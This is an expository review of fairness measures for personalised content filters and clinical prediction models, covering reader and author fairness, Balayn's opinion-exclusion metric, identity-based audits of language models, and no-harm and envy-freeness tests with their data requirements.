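So far *g* has been the reader's group, but a comment also has an author and may mention other people. *Neural Fair Collaborative Filtering* (2020) credits Burke with classifying fairness aims in recommender systems by whose interests are considered. Our shared filter has perfect demographic parity among readers, but it might not have parity among authors. For example, it might hide 30% of the comments by Black authors and 20% of those by white authors.

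When fairness to authors is measured, the correct label still depends on the reader. Among cases where a reader would not have objected to a comment, one can measure how often the filter hid it. If this rate is the same for Black and white authors, the filter's mistakes don't deprive one group of more readers than the other. But if many readers object to African-American English itself, hiding comments written in it from them does not count as a mistake, and these authors still lose their audience. Demographic parity among authors would reveal this loss, but it would also penalise a filter for hiding more comments from a group whose members happened to post more insults. A platform would do well to calculate both measures, though neither resolves what to do about prejudiced readers.

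Fairness to the people mentioned in a comment requires a different test. Agis Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) describe one in *Whose Preferences?*, due to Garg and others, which replaces one group's name in a comment with another's and checks whether the output changes. This assumes that both versions deserve the same treatment, and sometimes they don't. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that calling a Muslim a terrorist may do more harm than calling a girl one. They tested ten language models on 16,000 questions and found that existing methods of reducing bias may backfire when the right answer requires distinguishing between groups.

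*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) offers a more hopeful explanation of such failures. Models may detect the relevant differences but default to equal treatment, an easier rule, when they have to identify a difference and determine what follows from it at the same time. Splitting the two steps improved results for ten models on four benchmarks.

### Classifying sentences instead of people

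Balayn argues in a 2018 thesis that the traditional definitions of fairness don't fit subjective tasks at all. They were designed for systems that sort people, for example into likely and unlikely offenders, whereas a toxicity model sorts sentences "conditioned on people". On this view, unequal results for two groups of users would not harm the groups directly. Grouping users by protected attributes alone would also make little sense when the model can give every user a different output.

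This argument works well against demographic parity. Most applicants want a loan, so it matters if one group gets fewer of them, but there is no reason for women and men to have the same number of comments hidden. The argument works less well against equalised odds, which needs only an output, a group and a correct label. The label doesn't have to be a fact about a person, so the definition can also be applied to pairs of users and comments. The claim about harm also seems wrong to the extent that users care about what they see. In the invented example, all of the shared filter's mistakes affect women.

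Balayn's better objection is that people in the same group disagree. If the correct answer for women is whatever most women think, a woman who disagrees with most women is outvoted again. Using each woman's own label avoids this, but the group's error rate is still an average, so it can be low even when the error rate for her is high. Balayn therefore defines fairness as equal performance for each user. The thesis also keeps a group comparison as a second definition, which is equal performance for every combination of protected attributes.

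### Training on women's labels and men's labels

The objection about disagreement within groups was aimed at *Like trainer, like bot?* (Binns, Veale and colleagues, 2017), an early attempt to measure whose standards a toxicity classifier follows. Binns and colleagues used the Wikipedia toxicity data and kept only comments that both women and men had rated. For each comment, they averaged ten ratings drawn at random, with repeats allowed, from the women who had rated it. They did the same for men and for a balanced mix of both. They repeated this to get ten training sets of each kind, trained 30 simple classifiers, and tested them on new comments labelled in the same way.

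The table gives the share of toxic comments that the classifiers caught, as Binns and colleagues report it.

| Trained on | Tested on women's labels | Tested on men's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Women's labels | 42.7% | 46.7% |
| Men's labels | 42.0% | 46.4% |
| Balanced labels | 45.2% | 49.8% |

Training the toxicity classifiers on women's labels instead of men's made less than a point of difference. Both sets of classifiers missed about four points more of what women found toxic than of what men found toxic.

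By equalised odds, the classifiers were unfair to women, mainly because they missed more toxic comments when judged against women's labels than against men's. Binns and colleagues instead describe the unfairness as more false positives, meaning harmless comments that the classifiers call toxic. However, the share of harmless comments that the classifiers recognised was 97–98% for both groups' labels and never differed by more than 0.3 percentage points.

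It is not clear that this reflects a bias towards men's standards. Women made up 28.6% of the annotators and men 55.6%, so a comment with ten ratings would have had about three from women and five or six from men. Ten draws from three people mostly repeat the same few opinions, so the women's average is noisier and harder for any classifier to predict. Women also agreed with one another slightly less than men did (0.468 against 0.494 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement). On a five-point scale, women rated comments as less toxic than men did by an average of only 0.043 points, which is the reverse of the invented example.

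Binns and colleagues say they chose gender because balanced samples were easy to draw, and that it will rarely be the grouping that matters most. A platform may care more about whether its filter flags liberal comments more often than conservative ones. Binns and colleagues conclude that no classifier of offensive speech can be neutral and that no formula determines how far it must reflect each viewpoint. Some communities legitimately want uniform norms. Where a community wants diverse discussion instead, the worse error depends on why people with under-represented views leave. The filter should miss fewer offensive comments if those drive people away, and hide fewer comments if heavy moderation does. A developer who uses equal opportunity must decide in advance which error is worse, because the metric protects people from only one kind.

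### Audits that look for differences between users

Many audits of language models start from the opposite assumption to personalisation and treat a difference between users as a sign of bias. Whether they are right depends on the task. Zhong, Teku and Tandon (2025), in *Prompt Fairness*, had one language model rewrite questions in the supposed style of white or Black women or men and gave the results to another. When the task was to predict the income bracket of a person described in the question, accuracy ranged from 60% for the Black female style to 75% for the Black male style. This is plainly a defect, because a person's income doesn't depend on who asks about it. (The styles were a model's imitations, so real users might have fared differently.)

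Zhong and colleagues then extend the approach to open-ended prompts with no correct answer. They measure how far the distribution of responses for one group diverges from that for another, and interpret a large divergence as bias. This is close to demographic parity, except that it compares kinds of text instead of yes-or-no decisions, and it has the same weakness. They reduced the largest divergence from 0.28 to 0.22 by removing demographic cues from the prompts and combining several responses. On a subjective task, removing those cues could remove information that a personalised system needs, and taking a majority vote over the responses would again give everyone the same answer.

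In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) put 30 requests for career advice to two older models, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, while varying the user's stated age, gender and nationality. Neither model refused any request, but GPT-4 hedged more with younger men, using more words such as "might" and "could", and the tone of Llama's answers varied more broadly between identities. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues count these differences as fairness disparities because a hesitant answer can make a user less willing to act on good advice.

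They may be right about GPT-4's caution towards younger men, which is hard to justify, but they measured tone without any record of what the users wanted or needed. An immigrant whose visa depends on an employer may have good reason to want more cautious advice about resigning, and a word count would register that extra caution as a disparity too.

*Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2024) examines how a user's name affects the model's responses. It distinguishes third-person fairness, which concerns institutions that use AI to make decisions about others, from first-person fairness, which concerns biases that affect the users themselves. Personalised outputs on subjective tasks raise mainly first-person questions. OpenAI was concerned that a model might repeat gender or racial stereotypes from its training data. A name is a poor guide to a person's opinions, so adapting answers to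 it risks the ecological fallacy of inferring an individual's views from those of a group.

An audit can separate stereotyping from personalisation by varying identity and stated preference independently. If two users state the same preference but have different names, a difference between their answers may indicate stereotyping, unless identity is relevant to the question. Personalisation is meant to produce different answers when only the preference changes. The career-advice experiment could add a sentence to each prompt, such as a request for blunt advice, and check whether all eight identities got equally blunt answers. Like equalised odds, this compares groups only among users with the same *y*ᵤ.

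### People disagree about fairness too

Standard fairness metrics assume that people agree on which differences in treatment are unfair. Agis Lerner and colleagues tested that assumption with 1,000 annotators and 1,500 pairs of comments. The comments in each pair were similar but mentioned different groups, such as two religions. Each annotator judged 20 pairs, deciding whether deleting one comment and keeping the other would be unfair or could be justified.

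Answers varied with education, age and politics, but not detectably with gender. The odds of accepting different treatment were 0.79 times as high for annotators with only a high-school education as for those with at least a bachelor's degree. If 30% of the graduates accepted it in some case, about 25% of the high-school group would. The ratio was 0.85 for people aged 38 or over compared with younger people, and 0.81 for political independents compared with Democrats. (The paper's text reverses the effect of age, but its table shows older people favouring equal treatment more.) The researchers had selected pairs on which earlier annotators disagreed, so people probably agree more about ordinary cases.

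Annotators also guessed what the average American would say. The share of guesses that matched their own opinions ranged from 73% for LGBTQ+ annotators to 90% for people over 67. So a developer who asks people what society considers fair may mostly learn what those people themselves consider fair. This complicates individual fairness, because Dwork and colleagues wanted society to agree on the distance *d* when the true similarity is unknown. If people disagree about which comments deserve similar treatment, each person has a different *d*, and a filter that is fair by one person's standard can be unfair by another's.

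Agis Lerner and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict these judgements. As with Binns's classifiers, training on a group's own labels usually did not improve predictions of that group's judgements, and some groups, such as people aged 38 or over, were easier to predict whatever the training data. Combining classifiers for different demographic groups, with equal weight for each, predicted the judgements of people at the intersections of groups better than a single classifier that weighted every annotation equally. The combination gives small groups more influence than their numbers would, and annotators might also disagree about whether that is fair.

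## Unfairness as the exclusion of opinions

A toxicity filter can work equally well on average for women and men and still work badly for almost everyone who disagrees with the majority. Balayn and colleagues call this problem opinion exclusion, meaning that the system's outputs reflect some users' opinions less than others'. To measure it, they call a model unfair when it performs unequally across users. Performance usually means accuracy against each user's own labels, but developers can choose another measure.

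Equal accuracy is not quite the same as equal inclusion, because accuracy for each user mostly reflects the comments on which people agree. A filter that always follows the majority is 80% accurate for someone who disagrees with the majority on 20% of comments, but it is wrong about every comment in that 20%.

### From disagreement rates to a score

Balayn and colleagues compare groups of users in four steps:

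1. For each user, calculate the average disagreement rate, which is the share of their labels that differ from the majority label.
2. Put users with similar rates in the same group.
3. Calculate the model's accuracy for each user, then average these accuracies within each group.
4. Take the standard deviation of the group averages as the model's unfairness, and their mean as its general performance.

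If *K* groups have average accuracies *a*₁ to *a*_K, with mean *ā*, the unfairness is

√(Σ (*aₖ* − *ā*)² / (*K* − 1)).

They group users by how often they disagree with the majority label. They expect a conventional model to output something close to that label, so they treat a high disagreement rate as a sign that the model serves that user badly.

The metric distinguishes the two filters in the earlier example, which had the same average accuracy. One was right 80% of the time for 90 users and 40% of the time for ten dissenters, while the other was right 76% of the time for everyone. With the dissenters in one group and the rest in another, the first filter has an unfairness of 0.28 and a general performance of 0.60, compared with 0 and 0.76 for the second.

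Every group counts equally, regardless of size, so good results for a large majority can't hide poor results for a few dissenters. Equal weights also make it easier to compare results from different datasets. Adding more dissenters to the test data would lower the first filter's average accuracy but would not change its expected accuracy within each group.

The version in Balayn's thesis measures each group's accuracy separately for comments its users call toxic and comments they call non-toxic. Balayn calculates the standard deviation and mean for each kind of label, then averages the results. This is close to equalised odds with each user's own label as the correct answer, except that it groups users by disagreement instead of gender and produces a number instead of a pass or fail.

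### Grouping by comment, label or demographics

The same calculation works with other groups, which can help to explain where the inequality comes from. Balayn and colleagues suggest three:

- **Item ambiguity.** Developers group comments by how much their annotators agree. Low accuracy on contested comments suggests that the model has trouble learning opinions about them.
- **Label popularity.** They group individual labels by the share of the comment's annotators who gave the same one. Low accuracy on unpopular labels means that the model leaves out minority opinions.
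- **Demographics.** They group users by age, gender and education, to check whether the model serves some parts of the population worse.

If seven of ten annotators call a comment toxic, the comment has 70% agreement, the "toxic" labels have a popularity of 70%, and the "non-toxic" labels have a popularity of 30%. A filter that follows the majority matches all seven popular labels and none of the three unpopular ones. Such a filter can be 80% accurate for an annotator who sometimes disagrees with the majority, yet match none of that annotator's unpopular labels. Grouping labels by popularity makes this exclusion visible. Balayn still treats disagreement rates as the main measure, because the thesis defines fairness as equality between users, and uses the other groupings to look for causes.

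### Two models of the Wikipedia comments

Balayn and colleagues tested the metric on the Wikipedia toxicity data with two logistic regression classifiers. The first received only the comment and learned from majority labels. The second also received the annotator's demographics and learned from individual labels. On test data balanced between toxic and non-toxic labels, unfairness fell from 0.07 for the first model to 0.04 for the second, while general performance was 0.68 for both. The first model was least accurate for the users who disagreed most with the majority. The second was more accurate for them, but still less accurate than for other users.

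In the companion paper, Balayn and Bozzon report results for the same kinds of model with users in five disagreement groups, and also compare demographic groups. They subtract the standard deviation from one, so that a higher score means more equality.

| Groups compared | Measure | Majority labels, no demographics | Individual labels and demographics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement rate | Equality score | 0.93 | 0.96 |
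| Disagreement rate | General performance | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Demographics | Equality score | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| Demographics | General performance | 0.68 | 0.63 |

The second model was fairer to dissenters but much less equal between demographic groups, and its average accuracy across those groups was five points lower.

Both papers also include a hypothetical perfect model that reproduces every annotator's labels. The companion paper gives it an equality score of 0, but the formula gives 1, because the standard deviation of the group accuracies is 0. The printed figure is probably the standard deviation, which the other paper correctly reports as an unfairness of 0. With five groups, the lowest possible equality score is about 0.45, because the standard deviation of five accuracies is at most about 0.55, when two are 0 and three are 1. Balayn's thesis wrongly gives the range as 0 to 1. A score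 of 0.72 is therefore only about halfway between the lowest and highest possible scores.

### Why the two equality scores moved apart

The first model gave everyone the same answers, and dissenters were about equally common in every demographic group, so it made mistakes about equally often for each group. The second model treated the groups differently, and Balayn and Bozzon explain that it was more accurate for those with more training data. The dataset had very few annotators over 60.

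An invented example shows how both scores can be right. Suppose 90% of users belong to a large group and 10% to a small one, and a fifth of each group are dissenters. In both groups, the first model is right 75% of the time for users who usually agree with the majority and 55% of the time for dissenters, so its average accuracy is 71% for each group. The second model's accuracy is 74% for users who usually agree with the majority and 68% for dissenters in the large group, but only 54% and 48% in the small one. Compared with the first model, the second reduces the gap between dissenters and other users from 20 points to 6, but increases the gap between the large and small groups from 0 to 20.

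The design of the models probably made this worse. A logistic regression that receives demographics as separate inputs can make its predictions stricter or more lenient for a group, but only by the same amount for every comment. It can't learn, for example, that older people object to swearing but not to sarcasm. If a group has few annotators, that amount also depends on a handful of people.

Balayn and Bozzon conclude that the metric works and the model is at fault. That seems right, since a developer who looked only at disagreement groups would have missed the harm to small demographic groups. But the result also means that testing with one grouping isn't enough to call a system fair to users in general.

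It is less clear that demographics caused the improvement for dissenters, because the second model differed from the first in both its labels and its use of demographics. Balayn's thesis separates the two effects in an experiment on training data with equal numbers of popular and unpopular labels. Training on individual labels without demographics made accuracy more equal between groups but lowered mean accuracy. Adding demographics then raised the mean but made accuracy less equal, so the gain in equality in that experiment came from the labels. Balayn adds that some of this gain may come from having more training data, since each comment has several individual labels but only one majority label.

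### Equality through worse service

Making a model worse for the users it serves better, known as levelling down, can also make it more equal. Philosophers object that it is hard to see why a change should count as an improvement if it makes some people worse off and nobody better off. The objection is strong for a personal toxicity filter, because a dissenter gains nothing when the filter makes more mistakes for other people.

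Balayn recognises that a model can be perfectly fair by this definition and still very inaccurate. An extreme case is a filter that calls every comment non-toxic. In the thesis's version of the metric, the filter is right about 100% of "non-toxic" labels and 0% of "toxic" ones in every group. The standard deviation is therefore 0 for both labels, and the filter gets a perfect equality score under all four groupings and a general performance of 0.50.

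In one experiment, Balayn chose a model's settings, such as how strongly training discourages large weights, either for accuracy or for a weighted combination of the equality score and general performance. The second method raised the equality score across disagreement groups from 0.926 to 0.939, but lowered general performance from 0.612 to 0.568. Accuracy for a group one standard deviation below the mean would have fallen from about 54% to 51%, so even poorly served users probably got less accurate predictions. Overall accuracy was 77% in both cases, so it did not reflect these changes.

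Balayn also compared a model trained on majority labels with one that used individual labels and demographics. The table gives each score for the first model and then for the second.

| Grouping | Equality score | General performance |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement rate | 0.92 → 0.94 | 0.64 → 0.57 |
| Item ambiguity | 0.85 → 0.90 | 0.57 → 0.56 |
| Label popularity | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.53 → 0.55 |
| Demographics | 0.93 → 0.70 | 0.69 → 0.59 |

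By disagreement rate, the second model was more equal but worse on average. Its overall accuracy still rose from 71% to 77%. This could happen if it classified more comments as non-toxic, because most labels in the full test data are non-toxic, whereas general performance weights toxic and non-toxic labels equally. The result for label popularity is more encouraging because both scores improved.

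Accuracy can become more equal between groups without falling for either. Elsewhere in the thesis, Balayn reports that accuracy rose from 71% to 74% for users who usually agreed with the majority, and from 59% to 64% for those who disagreed 30–40% of the time. (The thesis's conclusion gives 66% instead of 64%.)

The 2019 result is harder to interpret. Since general performance stayed at 0.68 while unfairness fell, the better-served groups may have lost about as much accuracy as the dissenters gained. But rounding could hide an increase of almost one point in the mean. With five groups, that would be enough for one group to gain nearly five points without any other group losing accuracy. Exact accuracies for each group would show which happened, but the papers present them only as colours in a chart.

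Balayn and colleagues address levelling down by reporting general performance next to unfairness. This exposes the filter that labels everything non-toxic, but it doesn't establish how much accuracy a developer should give up for a given gain in equality. A lower mean also doesn't show whose results got worse. In the thesis, Balayn considered reporting the accuracy of the worst-served group instead, which would not reward a developer for making other groups worse off. Balayn rejected this because the lowest value depends heavily on the number of groups, and with more groups one of them is more likely to do badly by chance. That is a good reason not to rely on the lowest value alone, but developers could still publish it with the number of users it is based on.

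### Who ends up in the same group

The disagreement rate measures how often someone disagrees with the majority, but not in which direction. One user might object to comments that the majority accepts, while another accepts comments that the majority objects to. If each does this for 20% of all comments, both have a disagreement rate of 20% and are placed in the same group. A filter that is right 90% of the time for the stricter user and 50% of the time for the more lenient one averages 70% across the two, so the metric can't distinguish it from a filter that is right 70% of the time for both.

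Balayn and colleagues suggest looking for unfairness inside the groups by clustering annotators who label similarly. Clustering by agreement would separate the two users in the example. They never depart from the majority on the same comment, so they disagree with each other on 40% of comments, twice as often as either disagrees with the majority. In 2019, Balayn and colleagues considered such clustering impractical for many annotators who had labelled different comments. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) later clustered annotators by agreement and trained models to predict each cluster's labels. These models outperformed both majority-label models and models of individual annotators. The clusters were meant to improve prediction, but they could also serve as groups in a fairness test.

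People who make many mistakes are also counted among the dissenters. Someone who shares all of the majority's opinions but mislabels a quarter of comments at random has a disagreement rate of 25%. A filter that predicted their opinions perfectly would match only 75% of their labels. Developers could then close the gap only by serving other people worse, which brings back the levelling-down objection. The hypothetical perfect model avoids this problem because it reproduces every label, including the mistakes. Balayn and colleagues recommend removing the worst annotators before calculating the score, but their filtering method can't reliably separate occasional mistakes from minority opinions.

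### Small groups and arbitrary ranges

Few users have the highest disagreement rates. In Balayn's thesis, those who disagreed 30–40% of the time made up 0.38% of users, or about 16 people if the figure refers to all 4,301 annotators. Yet every group counts equally towards unfairness, however small it is. If five groups have accuracies of 72%, 71%, 70%, 68% and 59%, the unfairness is 0.052. Raising only the last figure to 64% lowers it to 0.032, so a difference of this size could depend on how well a model predicts the labels of about 16 people.

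Some demographic groups are also very small. With every group included, the equality score was 0.93 for the majority-label model and 0.70 for the model with demographics. When Balayn left out groups below a threshold of 100, the scores rose to 0.99 and 0.88. Small groups therefore account for much of the inequality, but not all.

Unfairness also depends on the choice of disagreement ranges. A filter that always follows the majority has an accuracy of one minus the user's disagreement rate. With five groups whose average rates are 5%, 15%, 25%, 35% and 45%, its unfairness is 0.16. If the test data include only users who disagree less than 25% of the time, and the five groups are half as wide, the same filter's unfairness is 0.08.

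In the thesis, Balayn scored the majority-label model twice, once with disagreement rates of up to 39% and once with rates of up to 30%. The narrower range raised the model's equality score from 0.917 to 0.942. Keeping the wider range but switching to the model with individual labels and demographics raised the score to 0.939, so the choice of range made slightly more difference than the choice of model.

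Balayn and Bozzon respond that developers should report the range or calculate the score for several ranges. This prevents misleading comparisons, but it weakens the claim that the metric is independent of the test data. Two scores are comparable only if the ranges match and each group has enough users.

### Simple models and later evidence

The experiments used a single dataset and logistic regression, which Balayn chose because it was fast to train, leaving more complex models for later work. Balayn and colleagues argue that the metric applies to any model and any subjective classification task. It can be calculated for all of them, since it needs only predictions and individual labels, but that doesn't mean individual labels and demographics would make other models fairer. The 2019 papers give no margin of error for their scores, but the thesis repeated its comparisons on ten divisions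 of the data and found that the rise in equality from 0.917 to 0.939 was statistically significant.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found less favourable results on HateXplain, a dataset of social media posts labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. It compared models trained on majority labels, soft labels and each annotator's labels. On posts where annotators disagreed, all three models predicted the majority label about 70% of the time. The gap between agreed and disputed posts, by the paper's measure, was 0.222 with majority labels, 0.225 with soft labels and 0.281 with individual labels.

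The HateXplain result does not directly test personalisation, because the model trained on individual labels averaged its predictions for different annotators. The paper acknowledges that this can erase minority opinions the model had learned. The second model in the Wikipedia experiments could give different users different answers. Still, the HateXplain result suggests that collecting individual labels does little for dissenters if the system then combines its predictions into one output.

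### Availability in IBM's toolkit

Balayn and colleagues wrote in 2019 that they were adding their approach to AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), IBM's open-source library for detecting and reducing bias. In a footnote to their paper, Balayn and Bozzon describe the tool and metric as available in AIF360.

The library's current documentation does not list the metric. AIF360's *Fairness Metrics* covers classes for comparing datasets and predictions, mostly by protected attribute. The *scikit-learn-Compatible API Reference* lists differences in selection and error rates, several measures of inequality between individuals, and loaders for datasets on income, credit and criminal risk. Neither page mentions annotator disagreement or lists the Wikipedia comments as a dataset, and the library's GitHub overview doesn't mention opinion exclusion. The 2019 footnote may refer to example code that never became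 a standard metric in the library, or that its developers later removed.

Developers can still calculate most of the metric with the library. One function computes a chosen measure for every combination of protected attributes, so they could enter each user's disagreement group as a protected attribute and choose accuracy as the measure. They would then calculate the standard deviation and mean themselves. The result would differ slightly from the original metric, because Balayn and colleagues first calculate an accuracy for each user, whereas the function would weight every label in a group equally, so annotators who had labelled many comments would count for more.

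## Guarantees that personalisation harms no group

A developer can reduce opinion exclusion by serving some users worse, because the metric improves when users are served more equally. Preference-based metrics instead test whether people would choose the predictions they get. By this standard, the personalised filter that hid 30% of comments from women and 20% from men is not unfair, because neither group would swap filters with the other.

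Zafar and others brought this idea to classification in 2017. They proposed that each group should prefer its own classifier both to any other group's and to a shared classifier trained to satisfy parity. Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019), in *Fairness without Harm*, kept the comparison between groups but replaced the parity-trained classifier with an ordinary shared one. They had medicine in mind, where doctors should help each patient and harm none.

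In one example, whatever predicts a positive result in group A predicts a negative one in group B. Classifiers trained separately for each group are wrong 33% of the time. A shared classifier follows A's pattern because A has slightly more people in the data, and it is wrong about B 67% of the time. Forcing the shared classifier to be equally accurate for both groups makes it wrong 50% of the time for each, so both would do better with separate classifiers.

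### The no-harm condition and envy-freeness

Suriyakumar and colleagues turn these preferences into two conditions for the "fair use" of group attributes. Write *h*₀ for the generic model, *h*_g for the personalised model's predictions for group *g*, and R_g(*h*) for the error rate of *h* among members of *g*. The no-harm condition, which the papers call rationality, is

R_g(*h*_g) ≤ R_g(*h*₀) for every group *g*.

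Envy-freeness is

R_g(*h*_g) ≤ R_g(*h*_g′) for every pair of groups *g* and *g*′.

The no-harm condition means that people lose no accuracy on average by revealing their group, and envy-freeness means that they gain none on average by lying about it. Each group is defined by a combination of all the attributes, such as women over 60, because a model can help women on average while harming older women.

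Neither condition requires groups to be served equally well. Both hold if everyone gets the generic model, since no group is worse off than it would be with that model and no group has a different model to envy. A toxicity filter that always follows the majority therefore satisfies both, however badly it serves dissenters. Testing for these conditions can reveal harm from personalisation, but it can't establish that a system includes minority opinions.

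### Testing with one extra model

A developer who has a personalised model can test both conditions with only one more model, a generic one trained without the group attributes. To test for envy, they run the personalised model again with a different group entered for each person.

Error rates on a sample vary by chance, so the developer needs a statistical test for each comparison. The no-harm condition fails for group *g* if R_g(*h*_g) is greater than R_g(*h*₀). The test starts by assuming that there is no harm and looks for evidence against this:

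- H₀: R_g(*h*₀) − R_g(*h*_g) ≥ 0
- H_A: R_g(*h*₀) − R_g(*h*_g) < 0

Suriyakumar and colleagues print both inequalities reversed, although their explanation fits the version above. Taken literally, their formulas would flag the groups that benefit from personalisation. Ustun and colleagues print the test in the right direction.

Checking *m* groups takes *m* tests for harm and *m*(*m* − 1) for envy, or 36 in total for six groups. To limit false alarms, both teams suggest a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Suppose the two models disagree about 20 older women, and the generic model is right about 15 of them. If the models were equally accurate for older women, a split at least this bad for the personalised model would happen about 2% of the time. That counts as harm at a 10% threshold, but not if it is one of 36 tests, because the correction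 lowers the threshold to 0.28%.

A model can pass because a group is too small for the harm to be detected. Ustun and colleagues justify starting from the assumption of no harm by noting that their classifiers already meet both conditions on the training data. They also mention the opposite approach, which is to keep the shared model unless there is enough evidence that separate models are better. That approach seems safer when some groups are small.

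### Why a better model can harm a group

Suriyakumar and colleagues constructed a small example in which personalisation halves the total number of errors but harms one group.

| Group | Correct answer | People | Errors of generic model | Errors of personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young women | Negative | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Young men | Positive | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Older women | Positive | 25 | 25 | 0 |
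| Older men | Negative | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 101 | 50 | 24 |

The generic model has no information about anyone, so it predicts the more common answer, "negative", for everyone. The personalised model is linear. It starts with a score for older men, adds one amount if the person is female and another if the person is young, and predicts "positive" if the total is above zero.

Older men need a negative score, while older women and young men need positive ones. The additions for being female and for being young must therefore both raise the score, so young women, who get both, end up with the highest score. For example, if older men score −1 and each addition is 2, young women score 3, although they need a negative score. A model of this kind must get at least one of the four groups wrong, and it makes the fewest errors when that is the smallest group, here young women. They would do better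 with the generic model, or by claiming to be older men.

The model fails because it is too simple to represent an interaction between sex and age. Giving each of the four combinations its own term would remove all the errors. The logistic regressions that Balayn trained on the Wikipedia comments also received demographics as separate inputs, so they had the same limitation.

Harm can also arise when developers choose between models by their total error. In another example from Suriyakumar and colleagues, a personalised model can use only one of two features. With the first, group B's errors fall from 20 to 5 and group A's stay at 20. With the second, A's errors fall from 20 to 10 and B's stay at 20. Developers choose the first because its total error is lower, so A reveals its group without getting better predictions. Suriyakumar and colleagues call this a violation of fair use, but in their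 table A is no worse off than with the generic model.

### Sleep apnoea and other clinical predictions

The same thing happens with real patients. Suriyakumar and colleagues trained a logistic regression to screen for obstructive sleep apnoea, with and without sex and age group. These are the error rates on the training data:

| Group | People | Generic | Personalised | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
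| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% | 11.3 |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% | −2.8 |
| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% | 1.2 |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% | 0.2 |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% | −2.6 |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% | 2.8 |
| All | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% | 1.0 |

The losses are small in absolute terms, about one extra mistake among the younger men and three among the older women. On test data, the corresponding model had an error rate of 34.2%, one percentage point higher than the generic model's, and one group did 9.6 points worse.

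Suriyakumar and colleagues repeated the comparison on six clinical datasets, with three types of model and three ways of using group attributes. For logistic regression with separate inputs for each attribute, they report a significant violation by error rate in four of the six datasets, although their table lists violations in five. Their counts of violations by AUC look unreliable. For one dataset, the table lists six violations in six groups even though every group's AUC improved. The test may have treated a higher AUC as worse, as it should treat a higher error rate.

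One might expect a separate model for each group to avoid these problems. The next table shows, in percentage points, how much such models reduced test error for logistic regression.

| Dataset | Patients | Overall gain | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep apnoea | 1,152 | 7.0 | 21.7 | −7.8 |
| Cardiac patients (eICU) | 1,341 | −0.9 | 13.0 | −8.6 |
| Cardiac patients (MIMIC) | 5,289 | 2.2 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
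| Heart disease | 181 | 2.6 | 10.6 | −8.4 |
| Mortality | 25,366 | 3.2 | 20.8 | −0.6 |
| Intensive care, by HIV status and age | 7,797 | 0.4 | 3.5 | −23.3 |

Separate models can represent any interaction, but each learns from fewer people. They helped some groups a great deal and harmed others, and no method was best in every case. The extreme figures are uncertain because only a fifth of each dataset was used for testing. For heart disease, that is about 36 patients across four groups.

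### Falling back on the better model

The simplest remedy is to give a harmed group the generic model's predictions. In the four-group example, this reduces the total errors from 24 to 0. Unlike levelling down, it helps the harmed group without making the others worse off.

Suriyakumar and colleagues applied the remedy to a model that predicted deaths among 2,066 patients with acute kidney injury. Adding sex and race to the model reduced the overall error rate by 1.4 points but raised the error rate by 2.7 points for black men and 1.9 points for men whose race was recorded as "other". Returning those two groups to the generic model removed the harm. The audit also found envy, since men in the "other" group would have gained 5.6 points by reporting any other race.

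Personalisation passed the no-harm test for black women because it reduced their error rate by 3.5 points. But the rate was still 55.5%, worse than random guessing. A separate model for black women increased the reduction to 33.1 points, so it can be worth looking for a better model even when personalisation passes the test.

Choosing the best model for each group is risky because, with many groups and models, some models will look better by chance. Ustun and colleagues address this with a procedure that builds a tree of groups by splitting people on one attribute at a time. It trains a classifier for each branch and uses a third of the training data to discard trees that cause harm or envy. With the version that minimises errors directly, they found no significant violations on the test data of any of their five datasets. Training a separate logistic regression for every group led to five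 violations. But the procedure sometimes widened the gap in accuracy between groups, which its conditions allow.

Another option is to let people decide whether to reveal an attribute. *Participatory Personalization in Classification* (Joren, Nagpal et al., 2023) describes systems that tell people how much accuracy they can expect to gain by doing so. Anyone who declines must get predictions at least as good as the generic model's. In the paper's version of the four-group example, the harmed group and the group that gains nothing both opt out, so the system avoids collecting data for no benefit.

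Joren and colleagues point out that guessing a missing attribute breaks the promise to people who opt out. Even a correct guess could give worse predictions to a group that personalisation harms. A chat assistant that infers a user's politics from conversation has the same problem, because the user doesn't get a generic answer by withholding the information.

### How much data a guarantee needs

To guarantee a benefit, a developer has to do more than fail to find harm. Monteiro Paes, Long and colleagues (2022), in *On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction*, define the benefit of personalisation as the smallest gain that any group gets:

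γ = min_g [R_g(*h*₀) − R_g(*h*_g)].

They then test whether γ is at least a chosen amount, such as one percentage point. On the Adult dataset, a standard collection of census records, personalisation reduced the overall error rate on the auditing data from 19.5% to 19.3%, but six of the eight groups did worse. The largest loss was 2.8 points, so γ was −2.8. The overall rate still fell because one of the two groups that gained contained 60% of the people.

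Each yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups and halves the number of people in each. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about the data, reliable testing with 50,000 people and a target gain of one point is possible for at most three such attributes. With 19 attributes, even testing everyone on Earth would not be enough. These are worst-case limits, and real data may be easier to test.

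Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025), in *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, extended the analysis to groups of different sizes and to predictions on a continuous scale. For yes-or-no predictions and equal groups, their formula for the minimum number of people per group is

log(1 + 4 · 2ᵏ(1 − 2*v*)²) / log(1 + ε²),

where *k* is the number of yes-or-no attributes, ε is the gain to detect, and *v* is the highest acceptable error probability for the test, averaged over false alarms and misses. With three attributes and *v* at 25%, a one-point gain requires about 22,000 people in each of the eight groups, while a five-point gain requires about 880.

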